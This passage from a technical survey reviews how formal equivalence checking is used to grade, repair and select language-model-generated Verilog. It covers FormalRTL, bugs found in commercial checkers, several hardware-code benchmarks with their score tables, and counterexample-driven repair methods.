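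Raia and colleagues needed a few weeks per circuit, much less time than the simulation-based process took. But they spent much of that time adapting the C code and guiding the proofs by hand. An automatic grader cannot do this manual work for thousands of candidates, so it would leave more of them undecided.

### FormalRTL

*FormalRTL* automates much of this work with language models. The system takes a C program and a written specification and produces Verilog in three stages.

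A planning stage uses a compiler to split the program into functions and find which ones call which others. GPT-4.1 then writes a short specification for each function. In the next stage, GPT-5 writes a Verilog module for each function, beginning with those that call no others. It also writes a harness, the code that gives both versions the same inputs and requires the same outputs. If the module has registers, GPT-5 sets the number of clock cycles after which the result must be ready.

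The open-source tool HW-CBMC then compares the module with its C function. If it finds a difference, a debugging stage reduces the counterexample to the signals that differ and prompts GPT-4.1 for a correction. The system switches to GPT-5 after five failed attempts and stops after 20.

The benchmark consists of arithmetic on two compact formats for fractional numbers. Its 16-bit operations come from SoftFloat, an established C library. For HiFloat8, an 8-bit format used in Huawei's AI chips, the researchers wrote the C code themselves. They ran the system 20 times on each of 23 modules. In 15 of them, every run ended with a module that passed the check. The main modules of each design gave these results:

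| Module | Passed at first attempt | Passed after corrections | Lines of Verilog, with submodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rounding | 80% | 100% | 210 |
| 16-bit addition | 65% | 100% | 1,130 |
| 16-bit multiplication | 15% | 95% | 566 |
| HiFloat8 addition | 70% | 100% | 818 |
| HiFloat8 addition over several cycles | 20% | 70% | 982 |
| HiFloat8 multiplication | 95% | 100% | 684 |
| HiFloat8 multiplication over several cycles | 60% | 80% | 757 |

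These rates apply only if all the submodules are already correct. The top module for 16-bit addition has only about 46 lines of its own, but two of the modules it depends on succeeded in 85% and 95% of runs, so the chance of completing the whole adder is about 81%, not 100%. The lower rates for designs that take several cycles show that timing remains difficult even when the C reference doesn't specify it.

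Splitting the program was essential for the largest design, a 16-bit adder. The system never succeeded when it received the C code only as text and had to write the whole adder at once. Counterexamples raised the success rate on one difficult module from 55% to 95%.

The finished circuits were correct but not efficient. The HiFloat8 multiplier was 37% larger than an engineer's version, and signals took 85% longer to pass through it.

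When one model writes both the design and the harness, a mistake in the harness can let a faulty module pass. *FormalRTL* relies on worked examples in the prompt to prevent this. A benchmark should supply the harness and fix the number of cycles, or the range of cycles, that it accepts.

### An open tool for several languages

*FormalRTL* notes that few open-source C-to-RTL checkers are still actively developed. Zhu and colleagues' EquivFusion, which shares several authors with *FormalRTL*, addresses this gap. It translates C, C++, PyTorch, Chisel, Verilog and netlists into one representation, so a benchmark could use whichever kind of reference already exists. The tool can pass its miters to three solvers, and it handles multi-cycle operations by unrolling the hardware for a number of cycles the user chooses.

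Comparing the two algorithms for sorting eight 8-bit numbers took 46 to 56 seconds, depending on the solver. The 8-bit dot product took two to three seconds. When the designs differed, the solvers found a counterexample in less than a tenth of a second. Faulty candidates may therefore be much quicker to grade than correct ones, although these are only two small examples.

EquivFusion accepts only C code that uses integers for all numbers, has loops that run a fixed number of times, and avoids `break` and `continue`. Zhu and colleagues designed it for arithmetic and exclude circuits that mainly control the order of events, such as those for communication protocols. A C reference is less useful for those circuits anyway, because what matters is often the timing of their signals.

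### Bugs in the checkers

C-to-RTL checkers have to interpret two languages with different rules for numbers, and they sometimes do so incorrectly. *Who checks the checkers?* (Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues, 2024) reported 16 bugs in three major commercial checkers. Nine were unsound, meaning the tool declared two different designs equivalent. The vendors had confirmed 12 of the bugs, including seven of the unsound ones. The tools' licenses prevented the team from naming them.

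The researchers found the bugs with Equifuzz, a tool that generates random tests. For each test, it generates a short program in SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. The program has no inputs, so it always returns the same number. Equifuzz runs the program to get that number, generates a Verilog module that outputs the number directly, and runs the checker to compare the program with the module. The two should be equivalent, so any other result points to a bug.

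This method finds only cases in which a checker rejects equal designs or stops with an error. But a rejection comes with a counterexample, which contains the wrong number the checker calculated. The researchers put that number into the Verilog module and reran the check. The tool then declared the two designs equivalent, although they no longer were. This produced a false proof from every false rejection they tried.

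One checker accepted the wrong encoding of the number 1. The C++ function returns 1 as a 64-bit floating-point number (3FF0000000000000 in hexadecimal). The tool treated this as equivalent to a circuit that outputs the integer 1, although it was documented as comparing bit by bit. Another tool incorrectly converted −1 from a format with fractional bits to an 8-bit integer, and accepted the bits FC instead of FF.

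Each bug required a combination of two or three operations, such as one conversion followed by another, which may explain why the vendors' own tests had missed them. Three of the nine unsound results involved invalid programs that the checker should have rejected. This matters for C references because C leaves the result of some operations undefined, including signed integer overflow. The author of a reference should avoid such operations.

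The study does not show how often these tools give wrong verdicts in practice. Equifuzz deliberately produces unusual combinations of number types, and the vendors fixed some of the bugs during the study. A benchmark can lower the risk by using plain fixed-width integers in its references. It can also run each proved candidate on a few hundred random inputs and compare the results with those of the compiled C program. The first test would have exposed either of the two wrong encodings.

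## What benchmarks graded by equivalence have found

VeriThoughts, RealBench, NotSoTiny and RTL-BenchLS all use equivalence checking to grade hardware code from language models. Their best published scores range from 12.0% to 95.6%:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best score | Model | Date of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriThoughts | Write a module from a question | 95.6% | Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 |
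| RealBench | Write a module from a long specification | 13.3% | o1-preview | July 2025 |
| NotSoTiny | Write a module missing from a project | 23.4% | Qwen3-Coder 480B | December 2025 |
| RTL-BenchLS, task 1 | Describe a design in plain language and rebuild it | 23.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2026 |
| RTL-BenchLS, task 2 | Restore a missing piece of a design | 28.2% | Llama 3.3 70B | June 2026 |
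| RTL-BenchLS, task 3 | Fix a reported bug | 12.0% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | June 2026 |

Much of this spread reflects the benchmarks rather than the models. They give models different information, leave out different tasks and apply different checks.

### VeriThoughts

Yubeaton and colleagues built VeriThoughts by having one language model write questions for about 25,000 published Verilog designs. They set aside 291 questions for testing. The grader compares each answer with the code the question was written for.

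For a combinational design, a pass proves that the answer matches the original for every input, but for a sequential design, it covers only about 25 rising clock edges, with all registers starting at zero. A timer that should raise an alarm after 100 clock cycles can therefore pass even if it never does. Both results hold only for the default parameter values.

The first scores date from May 2025. The table also shows the same models' results on VerilogEval, which uses testbenches. In the model names, 14B means 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

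| Model | VeriThoughts, pass@1 | VeriThoughts, pass@10 | VerilogEval, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.6% | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 88.4% | 98.3% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 98.1% | 28.1% |
| VeriThoughts-14B | 78.5% | 92.1% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.9% | 84.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 40.5% | 18.9% |

VeriThoughts-14B is a model that the team trained on other examples from the same dataset.

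VeriThoughts gives higher scores than VerilogEval despite its stricter grader, possibly because the two benchmarks were run with different limits on answer length. Yubeaton and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) on VeriThoughts and only 1,024 on VerilogEval. A model that reasons at length before answering can reach the limit before it finishes the Verilog, which may explain why Qwen3-14B did so badly on VerilogEval.

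The VeriThoughts test questions are probably also easier than the dataset as a whole. Yubeaton and colleagues describe them as a random sample, but they probably come only from the questions that DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote the dataset's answers, had already answered correctly. Its answers don't match the original code in roughly half of the dataset, and the human reviewer found that the question was wrong in 42 of 50 of these mismatches. In a random sample, about 42% of the questions would therefore be wrong, and no model could match the original code on much more than 58%. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash found a match for 98.3% within ten attempts. Leaving out the mismatches makes the test questions more reliable but removes many of the longer designs, since the original code typically has about 24 lines in the matching half and 50 in the other.

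Collini and colleagues tested 18 models on VeriThoughts in March 2026, using ten prompts for each. The prompts combined five styles with and without three worked examples. In some styles, the model first rewrote the specification or reasoned in writing. The table shows pass@1 for some of the models:

| Model | Benchmark's own prompt | Best of the ten | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 95.6% | 87.0% |
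| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.0% | 93.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.5% | 93.8% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 93.6% | 69.3% |
| VeriThoughts-7B | 76.4% | 76.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% | 65.8% | 7.0% |

GPT-5 mini scored more than five points higher than Gemini 3 Pro with the benchmark's own prompt, but adding the three examples put Gemini 3 Pro ahead by three points.

GPT-5 mini scored worst when the prompt asked it to rewrite the specification first, mostly because it often added a testbench to its answer, which made the grading fail. Once Collini and colleagues removed the testbenches, its scores were similar to those for the other prompts.

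VeriThoughts no longer separates the strongest models well. Four models in this table have best scores between 93% and 96%, but with 291 questions, a score of 93% has a margin of error of up to about three points.

### RealBench

RealBench has 60 module tasks, of which 40 come from a processor, 14 from an SD card controller and six from encryption and decryption circuits. Jin and colleagues wrote the specifications by hand, with diagrams and tables as well as text. The specifications average 197 lines, and each should contain everything another engineer would need to write the module.

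The formal check uses JasperGold to compare Yosys netlists. A completed proof means the module matches the reference for every sequence of inputs, provided the submodules it uses are correct. Jin and colleagues do not report how they counted unfinished proofs.

The best formal score, from July 2025, is 13.3% (eight of the 60 modules), by OpenAI's o1-preview. With so few tasks and only one attempt at each, the model's true success rate on similar modules could be between about 7% and 24%. Among the models that had 20 attempts per task, the highest score was GPT-4o's 11.7%, which it reached when it also received the diagrams as images. It scored 8.8% from text alone.

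Most answers failed before JasperGold could check them for equivalence. Only 17 of o1-preview's 60 answers compiled, and eight of those passed. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the older DeepSeek-V3 partly because it invented module headers.

The results also depend heavily on the kind of module. The table gives the formal pass@1 for three models:

| Kind of module | o1-preview | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o with images |
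|---|---|---|---|
| No submodules, combinational | 33.3% | 29.6% | 24.6% |
| No submodules, sequential without a state machine | 50.0% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| No submodules, sequential with a state machine | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| With submodules, combinational | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| With submodules, sequential | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Modules with submodules are difficult even when they contain little logic of their own. One of the processor's top-level modules has 643 lines of code but only seven circuit cells outside its submodules. Almost all of the code connects ports, and a single wrong connection can make the equivalence check fail. The same models would have scored much higher on a benchmark with fewer such modules.

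No model passed the testbench for any of RealBench's four complete systems, where it also had to write all the submodules.

*QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for the module tasks, graded only with RealBench's testbenches. GPT-5 scored 16.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19.6%. The paper's agent, built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 45.0%, or 27 of the 60 modules. It divides the specification into short pieces, assigns them to separate copies of the model and combines the resulting code.

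The agent's score is not comparable with o1-preview's 13.3%. Some of the 27 modules could still fail a formal check. The agent could also simulate its code with the same testbench that graded it, and correct the code up to ten times. With neither this debugging nor the index that finds relevant parts of the specification, the agent scored 20.0%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

The two teams' testbench scores also differ. GPT-4o scored 10.9% in Jin and colleagues' tests but 5.5% in Lyu and colleagues', even though both used RealBench's module tasks and testbenches. The teams may have used different model versions or prompts.

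### NotSoTiny

In *NotSoTiny*, the model receives the code of a Tiny Tapeout project with the body of one module removed, and has to write that module. It gets no written specification, so it must infer the module's function from the surrounding code. The first release, from December 2025, has 1,114 tasks, and the modules average 118 lines.

The surrounding code does not always determine what the missing module should do. For example, a decoder for a digit display might receive only the numbers 0 to 9 from the rest of the project. The complete chip then works the same whatever the decoder does for 10 to 15, but an equivalence check on the module alone would reject a version that differs from the original for those inputs.

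The grader uses Yosys, with induction to a depth of 30 for sequential modules. For these, a pass proves that the two modules keep agreeing once they have agreed for long enough, but it does not always prove that they agree from the start (as explained in the section on registers).

*NotSoTiny* tested 11 open models, meaning models that anyone can download. The table shows eight of them. The last column is a new calculation from the published averages:

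| Model | Compiled | Proved equivalent | Partition coverage | Coverage among answers that compiled but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 86.8% | 23.4% | 66.8% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% | 57.9% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 77.7% | 20.7% | 59.2% | 68% |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | 76.6% | 19.0% | 58.0% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.4% | 14.7% | 43.0% | 59% |
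| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.6% | 9.0% | 30.4% | 58% |
| HaVen-CodeQwen | 33.4% | 4.2% | 16.6% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% | 57% |

Here behavior is a bigger obstacle than syntax. Qwen3-Coder wrote valid Verilog for 87% of the tasks, but only about a quarter of those modules matched the original. On RealBench, far fewer of o1-preview's answers compiled, but almost half of those that did were correct.

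The models also rank differently on projects from different manufacturing runs. gpt-oss-120b wrote provably equivalent designs for 7.4% of the modules from one run and 31.8% from another, where it ranked first.

#### Partition coverage

Partition coverage gives partial credit. Yosys divides a design into pieces of logic, called partitions, and tries to prove each one equivalent to its counterpart. The score for an answer is

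$$\text{partition coverage} = \frac{\text{partitions proved equivalent}}{\text{all partitions}} \times 100\%$$

If the original module has three partitions and the answer matches two of them, the answer scores 67%. It would score 0% under an ordinary equivalence check.

A module can score high and still be far from usable. Suppose a module should add 1 to an eight-bit number, and the candidate gets every output bit right except the highest, which is always 0. If each output bit is one partition, the coverage is 87.5%, but the result is wrong whenever it should be 128 or more, which is half of all inputs. The score also gives a wire that is always 0 as much weight as the most complicated output. It may also be too high, because the proof for one signal can assume that others agree even when they don't.

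Partition coverage also adds less information about the models than the table suggests. An answer that does not compile presumably scores 0%, and one that passes scores 100%. If c is the share that compiled, e the share proved equivalent and v the average coverage, the average for the remaining answers is

$$\frac{v - e}{c - e}$$

Among Qwen3-Coder's answers that compile but don't pass, average coverage is (66.8 − 23.4) / (86.8 − 23.4), or 68%. The other three leading models have almost the same value, and the weaker Qwen2.5-7B reaches 57%. The large differences in overall coverage therefore come mostly from how many answers compile or pass completely. A typical failed answer from a strong model matches only slightly more of the original than one from a weak model.

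#### Memorized code and newer releases

Tiny Tapeout projects are public, so a model may have seen the missing module in training. *NotSoTiny* looked for signs of this by measuring how well models predict the reference code. For each module, the test averages the log-probabilities of the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, usually the bottom 20%. If even these tokens are fairly predictable, the model may have memorized the code.

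For 11 models from the second half of 2024, the references in RTLLM were clearly more predictable than those in NotSoTiny. This suggests the models had memorized less of NotSoTiny, although student and hobby projects may also be less conventional than textbook circuits. The test did not include the four leading models in the table, which are newer, but their scores give no sign of memorization. Models that had memorized the older projects should score higher on them, but Qwen3-Coder scored 18.0% on the oldest batch and 19.2% on the newest.

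*NotSoTiny* adds new projects to include tasks that models have not seen in training. A later release, labeled 26-07, includes a task to write the `gpio` module of a project called Titan Processing Unit. The 23.4% score is from the December 2025 release and should not be compared directly with scores on the later one, because the tasks differ.

Barcelona Supercomputing Center also runs the *TuRTLe Model Leaderboard* for hardware code. *TuRTLe* (2025) introduced the system behind it, which combines several existing benchmarks, and tested forty open models. In early February 2026, the top-ranked model had 32.5 billion parameters and averaged 73.75% for functional correctness, measured by simulation. The center added NotSoTiny a few days later and lists equivalence results separately, under "EQV", because they are not comparable with the functional scores, listed under "FNC".

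### RTL-BenchLS

*RTL-BenchLS*, from June 2026, has three tasks, none of which needs a specification written for the benchmark. The first two have 10,028 designs, but the models were tested on a sample of 420. The third uses 108 bugs from real hardware projects. The grader compares combinational designs in Conformal and sequential ones in JasperGold. A completed proof covers every input or input sequence.

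| Model | Task 1, plain language | Task 1, Python | Task 2, missing piece | Task 3, bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.1% | 52.1% | 26.8% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.5% | 39.5% | 27.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.6% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 39.8% | 22.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 25.0% | 21.9% | 4.0% |
| Mistral Large | 13.3% | 31.4% | 22.8% | 6.5% |
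| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.2% | 0.7% | 27.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6% | 18.8% | 28.2% | 8.3% |

#### Describing a design and rebuilding it

In the first task, the model reads a design and describes it, then writes the design again from that description alone. The original design serves as the reference, so nobody has to write a specification or a testbench.

One example is a 49-line circuit that calculates a 16-bit checksum. It shifts bits through a register and uses XOR to change the values at positions 0, 5 and 12. In its description, GPT-4o wrote only that "certain bits" are updated with XOR, so it could not rebuild the circuit. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the three positions and succeeded.

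A failure can come from a vague description or from a mistake in rebuilding the design, and the pass rate does not separate the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 23.1% when the description could be as long as the original code, but 17.1% when it was limited to half that length.

With Python as the intermediate form, its score rose to 52.1%. *RTL-BenchLS* concludes that models work better from executable or structured descriptions than from plain language. That may be true, but the Python programs had no length limit. They were slightly shorter than the Verilog on average, but a model could still use extra space on the designs that needed it. A model can also translate Verilog into Python almost line by line, which takes less understanding than explaining the design.

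In another test, the models could use any format but had the same length limit as for plain language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34.0%, 11 points higher than with plain language, which suggests that the format matters. The remaining 18-point gap with the Python score may come from Python itself or from the lack of a length limit.

The models sometimes wrote correct Verilog from incorrect Python programs. When *RTL-BenchLS* ran the Python on random inputs, it matched the original less often than the Verilog that the models later wrote from it. The models apparently used the Python as an outline and corrected some of its mistakes. It is less clear why Qwen3.5 scored only 0.7% through Python but 28.3% through C, though the difference looks more like a formatting problem than a lack of skill.

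*RTL-BenchLS* also ran the plain-language task on the designs in VerilogEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.1% on the original VerilogEval task and 62.2% when it had to describe and rebuild the same designs. Switching to the RTL-BenchLS designs, with the same model and task, lowered its score by 39 points to 23.1%.

#### Restoring a missing piece

The second task removes one block of code or one use of a submodule from a design. The model describes what the missing piece does, then writes it using that description and the rest of the code.

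*RTL-BenchLS* is inconsistent about how this works. Its text says the model sees the missing piece before describing it, but its formula gives the model only the remaining code. If the text is right, the task tests whether a model can summarize code and restore it. If the formula is right, the model has to guess the function from context, as in NotSoTiny.

In one of the designs, an eight-bit circuit can add or subtract, and the missing line sets a flag when the result is too large for a signed number:

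```verilog
// original
overflow = intermediate_carry[6] ^ carry;

// GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5
overflow = (a[7] & b[7] & ~sum[7]) | (~a[7] & ~b[7] & sum[7]);
```

The second version is a standard overflow formula for addition. It reports an overflow if both inputs have the same sign and the result has the opposite sign. The rejection was fair because this formula fails for subtraction. For example, 100 − (−100) is 200, which is outside the range of −128 to 127, but the formula reports no overflow because the inputs have different signs.

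The eight models scored between 21.9% and 28.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest at describing designs in plain language, came first. *RTL-BenchLS* suggests that this task depends less on a model's size. But with 420 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the order of the leading models could easily be due to chance. The narrow range could also mean that some missing pieces were easy for every model to infer and others were impossible.

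#### Fixing a reported bug

In the third task, the model receives a bug report, the faulty module and the surrounding code, and its repair must behave exactly like the maintainers' version. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, fixing 13 of 108 bugs (12.0%), only four more than Llama 3.3.

The maintainers' patches add 42 lines and remove 29 on average. A patch of that size may include improvements that the bug report doesn't mention, in which case a model that correctly fixes only the reported bug would fail the equivalence check. In the case from the Ibex processor, the maintainers' patch may itself have been faulty. For both reasons, 12.0% is a poor estimate of how often the model can repair a bug, since an engineer might have accepted some of the rejected repairs.

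### Why the scores do not form a ranking

Scores depend heavily on the benchmark, as results for the few models tested on more than one show. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.6% on VeriThoughts and 3.5% on NotSoTiny. GPT-4o scored 8.8% on RealBench and between 6.3% and 39.8% on the RTL-BenchLS tasks in the table. The gap between o3's 92.6% and Qwen3-Coder's 23.4% is therefore almost no evidence of which model writes better Verilog.

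One reason is that the prompts give the model different amounts of information. RealBench provides almost 200 lines of specification, VeriThoughts provides a question deliberately written to leave something for the model to work out, and NotSoTiny provides only the rest of the project. In the first RTL-BenchLS task, the model has to write its own specification.

The benchmarks also filter their tasks differently. NotSoTiny dropped 64% of its tasks because their references failed a self-check. VeriThoughts seems to have kept only questions that another model had already answered correctly, which makes its tasks easier. RTL-BenchLS removed very short designs and those that closely resembled others, which probably made its tasks harder.

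The checks could give different scores to the same answers on the same tasks. Suppose a benchmark asks for a timer that raises an alarm after 100 cycles, and a counter that goes from 0 to 3, outputs 1 at 3 and stops whenever an enable input is 0. One answer is a timer whose alarm never goes off. Another is a correct counter that stores its values in Gray code, where only one bit changes at each step (00, 01, 11, 10).

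| Candidate | Correct | VeriThoughts check | NotSoTiny check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer without a working alarm | No | Pass | Fail |
| Counter in Gray code | Yes | Pass | Fail |

The VeriThoughts check accepts some faulty designs, including the one with the missing alarm, because it stops before the fault affects the outputs. The NotSoTiny check finds this fault because induction can start with the timer at 70, so that the outputs agree for 30 cycles and then differ when the alarm is due. But it rejects some correct designs. It cannot prove the two counters equivalent, for the same reason that it failed on the counter and the ring with an enable input.

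Unfinished proofs can also count against a model. VeriThoughts labels an answer as a match only if the check succeeds for every module, so an answer fails if the solver can't finish one of them. NotSoTiny's method reports only whether it proved a match, so it can't distinguish a wrong design from an undecided one. RTL-BenchLS defines its pass rate as the share of designs proved equivalent, so undecided proofs should count as failures there too.

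Some RTL-BenchLS scores don't fit that definition. Six of the eight scores for the second task don't match any whole number of passes out of 420. For example, the best score is 28.2%, but 118 passes would be 28.1% and 119 would be 28.3%. On the third task, GPT-4o's 6.3% and GPT-4o mini's 4.0% are also impossible with 108 bugs. The researchers may have averaged several runs or left out cases the tools couldn't process. If they left out different cases for different models, even the scores within one column are not strictly comparable.

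Scores for the same model on the same benchmark can also differ between papers. Yubeaton and colleagues report 36.9% for Qwen2.5-14B on VeriThoughts, and Collini and colleagues report 57.9% with the benchmark's own prompt. The two teams used different sampling settings, and their evaluations may have differed in other ways too.

Comparisons between models are most reliable when one team tests them on the same release, with the same prompts and checker settings. Even then, the ranking may not hold on other tasks. Across the 18 models tested by Collini and colleagues, scores on VeriThoughts and VerilogEval had a linear correlation of 0.87, which is unsurprising for a group that ranges from very small models to Gemini 3 Pro. Strong models can still rank differently on the two benchmarks. With the benchmarks' own prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 scored one point higher than Gemini 3 Flash on VeriThoughts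 but more than 23 points lower on VerilogEval.

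## Using the verdicts to repair, select and train

A language model can use the counterexample from a failed equivalence check to correct its design. The verdicts also help to choose among several answers and to build and grade training data.

### Turning a counterexample into feedback

A counterexample contains a value for every signal at every step, which is more than a model needs. A repair system typically works in a loop:

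1. It finds the first step at which an output is wrong.
2. It keeps the signals that can affect that output and drops the rest.
3. It gives the model the specification, the current code, the inputs, and the expected and actual outputs.
4. It checks the model's new version and starts again if the solver finds another difference.

In one of Tran's tests, an arithmetic unit should compute `a | b` for operation code 3 but computes `a & b`. If `a` is 1 and `b` is 0, the result should be 1 but is 0. The model has to change one character.

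A model could also respond to a counterexample by adding a special case for that one input. This can work against a fixed testbench with a few test cases, but a solver will find another failing input. A design that takes two eight-bit numbers might need thousands of special cases to pass.

The loop also carries errors from the reference into the model's design. In the `dffrle_s` example, feedback from the check would push the model to replace the asynchronous reset specified in the question with the reference's synchronous one.

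### Repair without a trusted reference

Benchmarks come with a reference design to check against, but an engineer who asks a model for a new design usually doesn't have one. Some repair systems therefore have the model write the formal checks too.

In Liu and colleagues' VERI-SURE, a model writes the Verilog, a testbench and the debugging checks described earlier, which include timing assertions and a small reference for the combinational outputs. If the design fails in simulation, the system traces the failure to a few blocks of code and lets the model edit only those. The prompt includes any counterexample as a hint. The system undoes edits that don't bring the design closer to passing.

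With GPT-5.2, VERI-SURE solved 195 of 209 problems (93.3%). GPT-5.2 alone solved 160 (76.6%), and 163 (78.0%) when it could revise its code using simulator messages. Of the 209 problems, 156 come from VerilogEval and 53 are new. VERI-SURE needs no reference design, but it does need a trusted testbench, which it can also consult while working.

Without the formal checks, VERI-SURE solved 49 of the 67 hardest problems instead of 57. The test also removed the assertions, which run in simulation, so the drop can't be attributed to the equivalence proofs alone. Over the full benchmark, the system called the solver 30 times and got no verdict in four cases.

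Tran's open-source pipeline, from July 2026, has no reference or trusted testbench and relies instead on properties that GPT-4o writes from the specification. Tran planted one bug in each of six small modules. The pipeline repaired the arithmetic unit in all five runs, in about 17 seconds each, but none of the other modules passed in 23 valid runs. In five of those runs, the pipeline rejected the model's correct repair of a counter, as described earlier. An arbiter failed because its specification required it to grant requests in turn, which needs memory, but the module was supposed to be combinational. The model never fixed the bugs in a serial transmitter and a queue, which involve several clock cycles.

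A failed property doesn't always mean that the code is wrong, because the model may have written the property incorrectly. Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, have a model decide whether each counterexample comes from the code, the specification or the property, and then correct the faulty part. Their system also translates the properties into plain language and adds them to the specification before the model writes any code. The table gives the average pass@1 for five models:

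| Tasks | Original specification | With added requirements | After one round of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point unit (9 tasks) | 4.9% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| OR1200 processor (38 tasks) | 17.0% | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| CVDP benchmark (76 tasks) | 39.3% | 47.1% | 50.1% |

Counterexamples helped more when the specification was precise. On the processor tasks, they added 11 points to DeepSeek-V4's score with the expanded specification, but only 6 with the original one. After repair, about 80% of the floating-point designs still failed the final grading, which includes an equivalence check against a trusted reference.

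### Repairing the specification

When a trusted reference supplies the expected output in a counterexample, that output no longer depends on the model's reading of the specification. FormalRTL uses a C program as the reference. *VeriLadder* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) uses existing Verilog code, but corrects the specification instead of the code.

One study starts with RTLCoder, a training dataset of instructions and designs written by GPT-3.5. Many of its instructions are too vague to determine the circuit. One model rewrites each instruction with access to the code. A second model, which sees only the new text, writes the module five times, and a checker compares each attempt with the original code. If none matches, the first model receives a counterexample and revises the text, up to twice.

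One design adds two 8-bit numbers and outputs 255 if the sum exceeds 255. The first rewritten specification wrongly described the sum as wrapping around. For inputs of 255 and 128, the original design outputs 255, but the rebuilt one output 127. The revised specification compared the full sum with 255, and all five new attempts matched the original.

The second model could rebuild 26.1% of 14,385 designs from the original instructions, 74.0% from the rewritten specifications, and 78.2% after the revisions based on counterexamples. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite. The revisions let the model rebuild about 600 of the 3,700 designs that were still failing.

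A specification can pass this test and still be ambiguous, because only one of the five attempts has to match. The check is also not a full proof for sequential designs, because the solver covers only 20 clock cycles with all registers starting at zero, followed by three random simulations of 3,000 cycles. If the original code contains a bug, the new specification describes the bug as intended behavior, although the dataset flags suspected cases.

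### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Without a reference, a solver can still compare several answers to the same prompt. Khosh Solat and colleagues propose sampling eight answers, checking every pair for equivalence and grouping the equivalent ones. If the specification allows only one behavior and there is more than one group, at least one answer must be wrong, so the method rejects the set. If all the answers fall into one group, it accepts them.

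Eight answers make 28 pairs, but a program can skip most of the checks. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C, so the program only needs to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. This takes seven checks when all eight answers agree.

Choosing the largest group would be less reliable. One VerilogEval problem asks for a module that reverses the order of eight bits. Five of the eight answers contained this line:

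```verilog
assign out = {in[7], in[6], in[5], in[4], in[3], in[2], in[1], in[0]};
```

The line lists the bits in their existing order, so the output equals the input. A majority vote would have chosen this wrong answer, but the agreement method rejects the set if any other answer behaves differently.

The team's proposal, dated August 3, 2026, tests the method on VerilogEval with one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The team used the benchmark's references only to grade the result. It excluded 39 of the 156 problems and also left unresolved results out of its statistics, which cover 110 problems:

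| Result of the comparison | All answers correct | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 44 | 3 |
| More than one group | 0 | 63 |

The method flagged 63 of the 66 problems with a wrong answer, or 95.5%. It raised no false alarms, but this was guaranteed because the team defined a correct answer as one equivalent to the reference. Such answers are also equivalent to each other, so they can never form two groups.

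Agreement was misleading in three of 47 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%. One of the three problems was to design a circuit that processes a number of any length as its bits arrive, but all eight answers stored the bits in a 32-bit register.

Khosh Solat and colleagues also tried simpler warning signs, such as the length of the specification and the similarity of the answers' text. When each was set to raise no false alarms, the best caught only 7.6% of the problems with a wrong answer. This setting favors the solver, which cannot raise a false alarm here. A fairer measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method ranks a problem with a wrong answer above one without. Guessing would score 0.5. The solver scored 0.977 and the best simple method scored 0.877.

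The method can reject correct answers because they disagree with each other. For example, if a specification doesn't fix the number of clock cycles, two correct multipliers may produce their results at different times. A rejection also doesn't show which answer is wrong. The method rejected the answers to 57% of the problems in this test, and some of those problems may have had several correct answers among the eight.

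Simulation could group the answers with less computation. According to Khosh Solat and colleagues, an earlier system called VRank groups answers by their outputs on a testbench that a language model wrote. But two answers that differ only on untested inputs, like the two air quality modules, end up in the same group.

### Choosing training pairs

Equivalence checks can also find training examples in which the code doesn't match the question. Yubeaton and colleagues tested how much such mismatches matter by training Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of about 10,000 examples from VeriThoughts. Each example included the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its answer. The table gives pass@1:

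| Training examples | VeriThoughts | VerilogEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 25.6% |
| Matched, with the original code | 75.5% | 34.6% |
| Mismatched, with the original code | 51.0% | 37.2% |
| Mismatched, with DeepSeek-R1's code | 82.8% | 37.3% |

Matched examples were much better than mismatched ones with the original code on VeriThoughts, but slightly worse on VerilogEval. The difference on VerilogEval is about four problems, so it may be due to chance.

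The large gap on VeriThoughts probably has more than one cause. In a mismatched example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning leads to the code it wrote, but is followed by the original code, which describes a different circuit. When the team trained on questions and code without the reasoning, the gap shrank from 24.5 points to 4.1.

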